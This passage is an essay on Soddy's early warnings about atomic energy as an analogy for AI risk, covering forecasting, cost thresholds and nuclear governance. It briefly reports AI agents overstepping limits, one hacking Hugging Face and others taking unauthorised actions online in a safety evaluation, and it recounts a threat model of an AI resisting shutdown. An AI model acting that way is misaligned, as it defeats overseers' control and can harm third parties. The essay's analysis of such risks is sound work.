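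Aird's main objection was to how the cases were chosen. People looking for expert blunders had found four, and he thought they could have done so almost as easily if experts were right about technology 99 per cent of the time as if they were right 1 per cent of the time. This is the false alarm problem in reverse, because nobody can work out how often denials fail by looking only at the ones that did.

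One reader of Aird's post argued that if Rutherford's dismissal provoked the discovery, forecasting looks even harder, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that effect. Aird partly conceded the point. Another reader objected that if experts say "remote" when they mean ten per cent, the public cannot tell from their statements whether a danger is near. A third defended small samples, saying that someone with no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot from weighing one. Aird answered that he worried less about the small number of cases than about whether they were representative.

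In the most useful reply, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even hand-picked examples are informative if they come from a small enough pool. If flight and nuclear weapons are among the 100 most important technologies, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies have surprised almost everyone. This supports a modest version of Ord's claim. The same argument is harder to make for Soddy, because nobody has a list of all the early warnings from which his was picked.

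Yudkowsky later drew a lesson that fits Soddy's record better. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote, "Nuclear weapons were called, but not nuclear weapons in 1945." He argued that people can sometimes foresee that a technology will arrive eventually, but almost never get the date right until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

### How much attention a warning deserves

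The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has argued that the greater the possible damage, the less convincing a warning should have to be before people pay attention to it. Rabi made much the same point to Fermi. It fills a gap in Chivers's argument by explaining why a fairly small probability might justify concern.

The chance of catastrophe needed to justify a response depends on what the response costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that the response is certain to prevent it. A response that costs 1 unit is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent, and both results in the table, 24 per cent and about 10 per cent, are well above that. A response that costs 200 units is worthwhile only if the chance is above 20 per cent, so the careful experts' 24 per cent justifies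 it but the excitable experts' 10 per cent does not. The false alarm rate can therefore determine whether a high-cost response is worthwhile, though it hardly matters when the cost is low.

The proposals that Chivers discusses differ in this way. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted the law to require large AI developers to disclose how they test their models for safety. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an indefinite moratorium on training large models and for countries to be willing to bomb data centres that broke the rules. Soddy's example might persuade someone to support Amodei's proposal, but it is far from enough to justify Yudkowsky's, which rests on other arguments about AI.

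Price's principle rewards exaggeration. Anyone who judged warnings by the size of the threatened damage would have paid more attention to the Earth-destroying weapon Soddy described in 1904 than to the explosive he described in 1915, although the 1915 warning was much closer to the truth. Estimates of damage therefore need evidence, just as estimates of probability do.

### Whether acting early helps

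People also use Soddy's case to argue that it is worth acting on a warning early. Hardly anyone acted on his warning, so the case offers little support for this argument, and it can't show that early action would have failed either.

Later nuclear history is more useful as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear technology. In one of them, the researcher Katja Grace examined Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and to alert governments. She found that he had limited or ambiguous success, although his campaign for secrecy probably helped later censorship to develop and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

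Governments considered much bolder measures after the bomb existed. Zaidi and Dafoe, two other researchers in Hatz's review, describe a period between 1944 and 1951 when plans that would normally have seemed naive were taken seriously. The American Baruch Plan, for example, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this brief openness to the bomb's spectacular impact and the sense of crisis, so the bomb itself seems to have influenced governments more than the three decades of warnings before it.

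It is also hard to say what governments could usefully have done in 1915. Nobody knew about fission, let alone that a bomb would need uranium-235. A government that took Soddy seriously might have pointlessly restricted research into speeding up the decay of radium. Soddy actually asked people to work out how to prevent wars between nations that had recently been friendly. This was good advice and did not depend on knowing the physics, but it would have been just as good without atomic energy.

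Ord draws a more practical lesson from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. As Hatz reports, Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos, so Ord doubts that a leading AI project could keep far enough ahead of its rivals to leave safety research until the last moment. This argument for starting safety research early does not depend on Soddy's forecast.

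### How AI differs from atomic energy

Apart from Chivers's essay and a blog that reposted part of it, explicit uses of Soddy in the AI debate of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Writers usually cite the bomb itself. The historian Timothy Garton Ash used Hiroshima as his comparison in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), and Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) used the Manhattan Project to argue that scientists have considerable influence and a matching responsibility. Hatz's review does not mention Soddy either, and the studies it describes of how nuclear weapons emerged begin with the discovery of fission in 1938.

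In one respect, warnings about AI are better founded than Soddy's were. Soddy had no mechanism, whereas physicists in 1938 had a reaction they could study, and people who warn about AI can point to systems that already work and sometimes misbehave. Scientific American's Chris Stokel-Walker reported that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and went far beyond what the researchers had intended. Agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

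These incidents fall far short of human extinction, so linking them to it takes a further argument. Chivers gives a short one, in which a very capable AI pursues its goal too literally, gathers resources and resists being switched off because that would stop it from reaching the goal. He also admits that today's language models don't look much like the relentlessly goal-driven machines people pictured when he wrote his book. One researcher at a large AI company told him that he now worried less about AI going out of control and more about people misusing it. Soddy's fears had shifted in a similar way, from a planet that might explode by accident to governments with a terrible weapon. But this similarity doesn't show that misuse is the real danger of AI too, because the planet was safe for reasons of physics that don't apply to software.

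Soddy had the advantage of discussing a measured physical quantity, the energy of radioactive decay. His figures were rough, but anyone who doubted them could check the measurements. The only open question was whether people could release the energy.

The disputed dangers of AI have no such measure. Researchers can test how well a model writes code or finds security flaws, but they cannot measure the chance that a future system will escape human control. Personal estimates vary enormously. Garton Ash reports that Elon Musk predicts an age of abundance while allowing a 10 to 20 per cent chance that killer robots murder everyone, and that Hinton's intuition is "we're toast". In 1909 a sceptic could accept Soddy's figure for the energy and still doubt that anyone would ever release it. With AI, people disagree about both the size of the danger and whether it will come.

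Hatz lists further differences that matter for policy. AI is software that is hard to monitor, it has uses throughout the economy, and private companies lead its development. She argues that the comparison with nuclear technology can still be useful, for instance by showing which policies are unlikely to work for AI. This is a reasonable defence of learning from the Baruch Plan. It is a much weaker defence of using Soddy to judge whether the warnings about AI are true, because that argument works only if the two warnings are alike in the ways that made Soddy's come true.

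In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects to nuclear comparisons for other reasons. He argues that they are quietly reassuring, because everyone knows that the nuclear arms race was managed in the end. He also thinks they obscure the role of money, and cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The financial contrast with AI is even greater in Soddy's case, because in 1915 no company made money from atomic energy and heeding his warning would have cost investors almost nothing.
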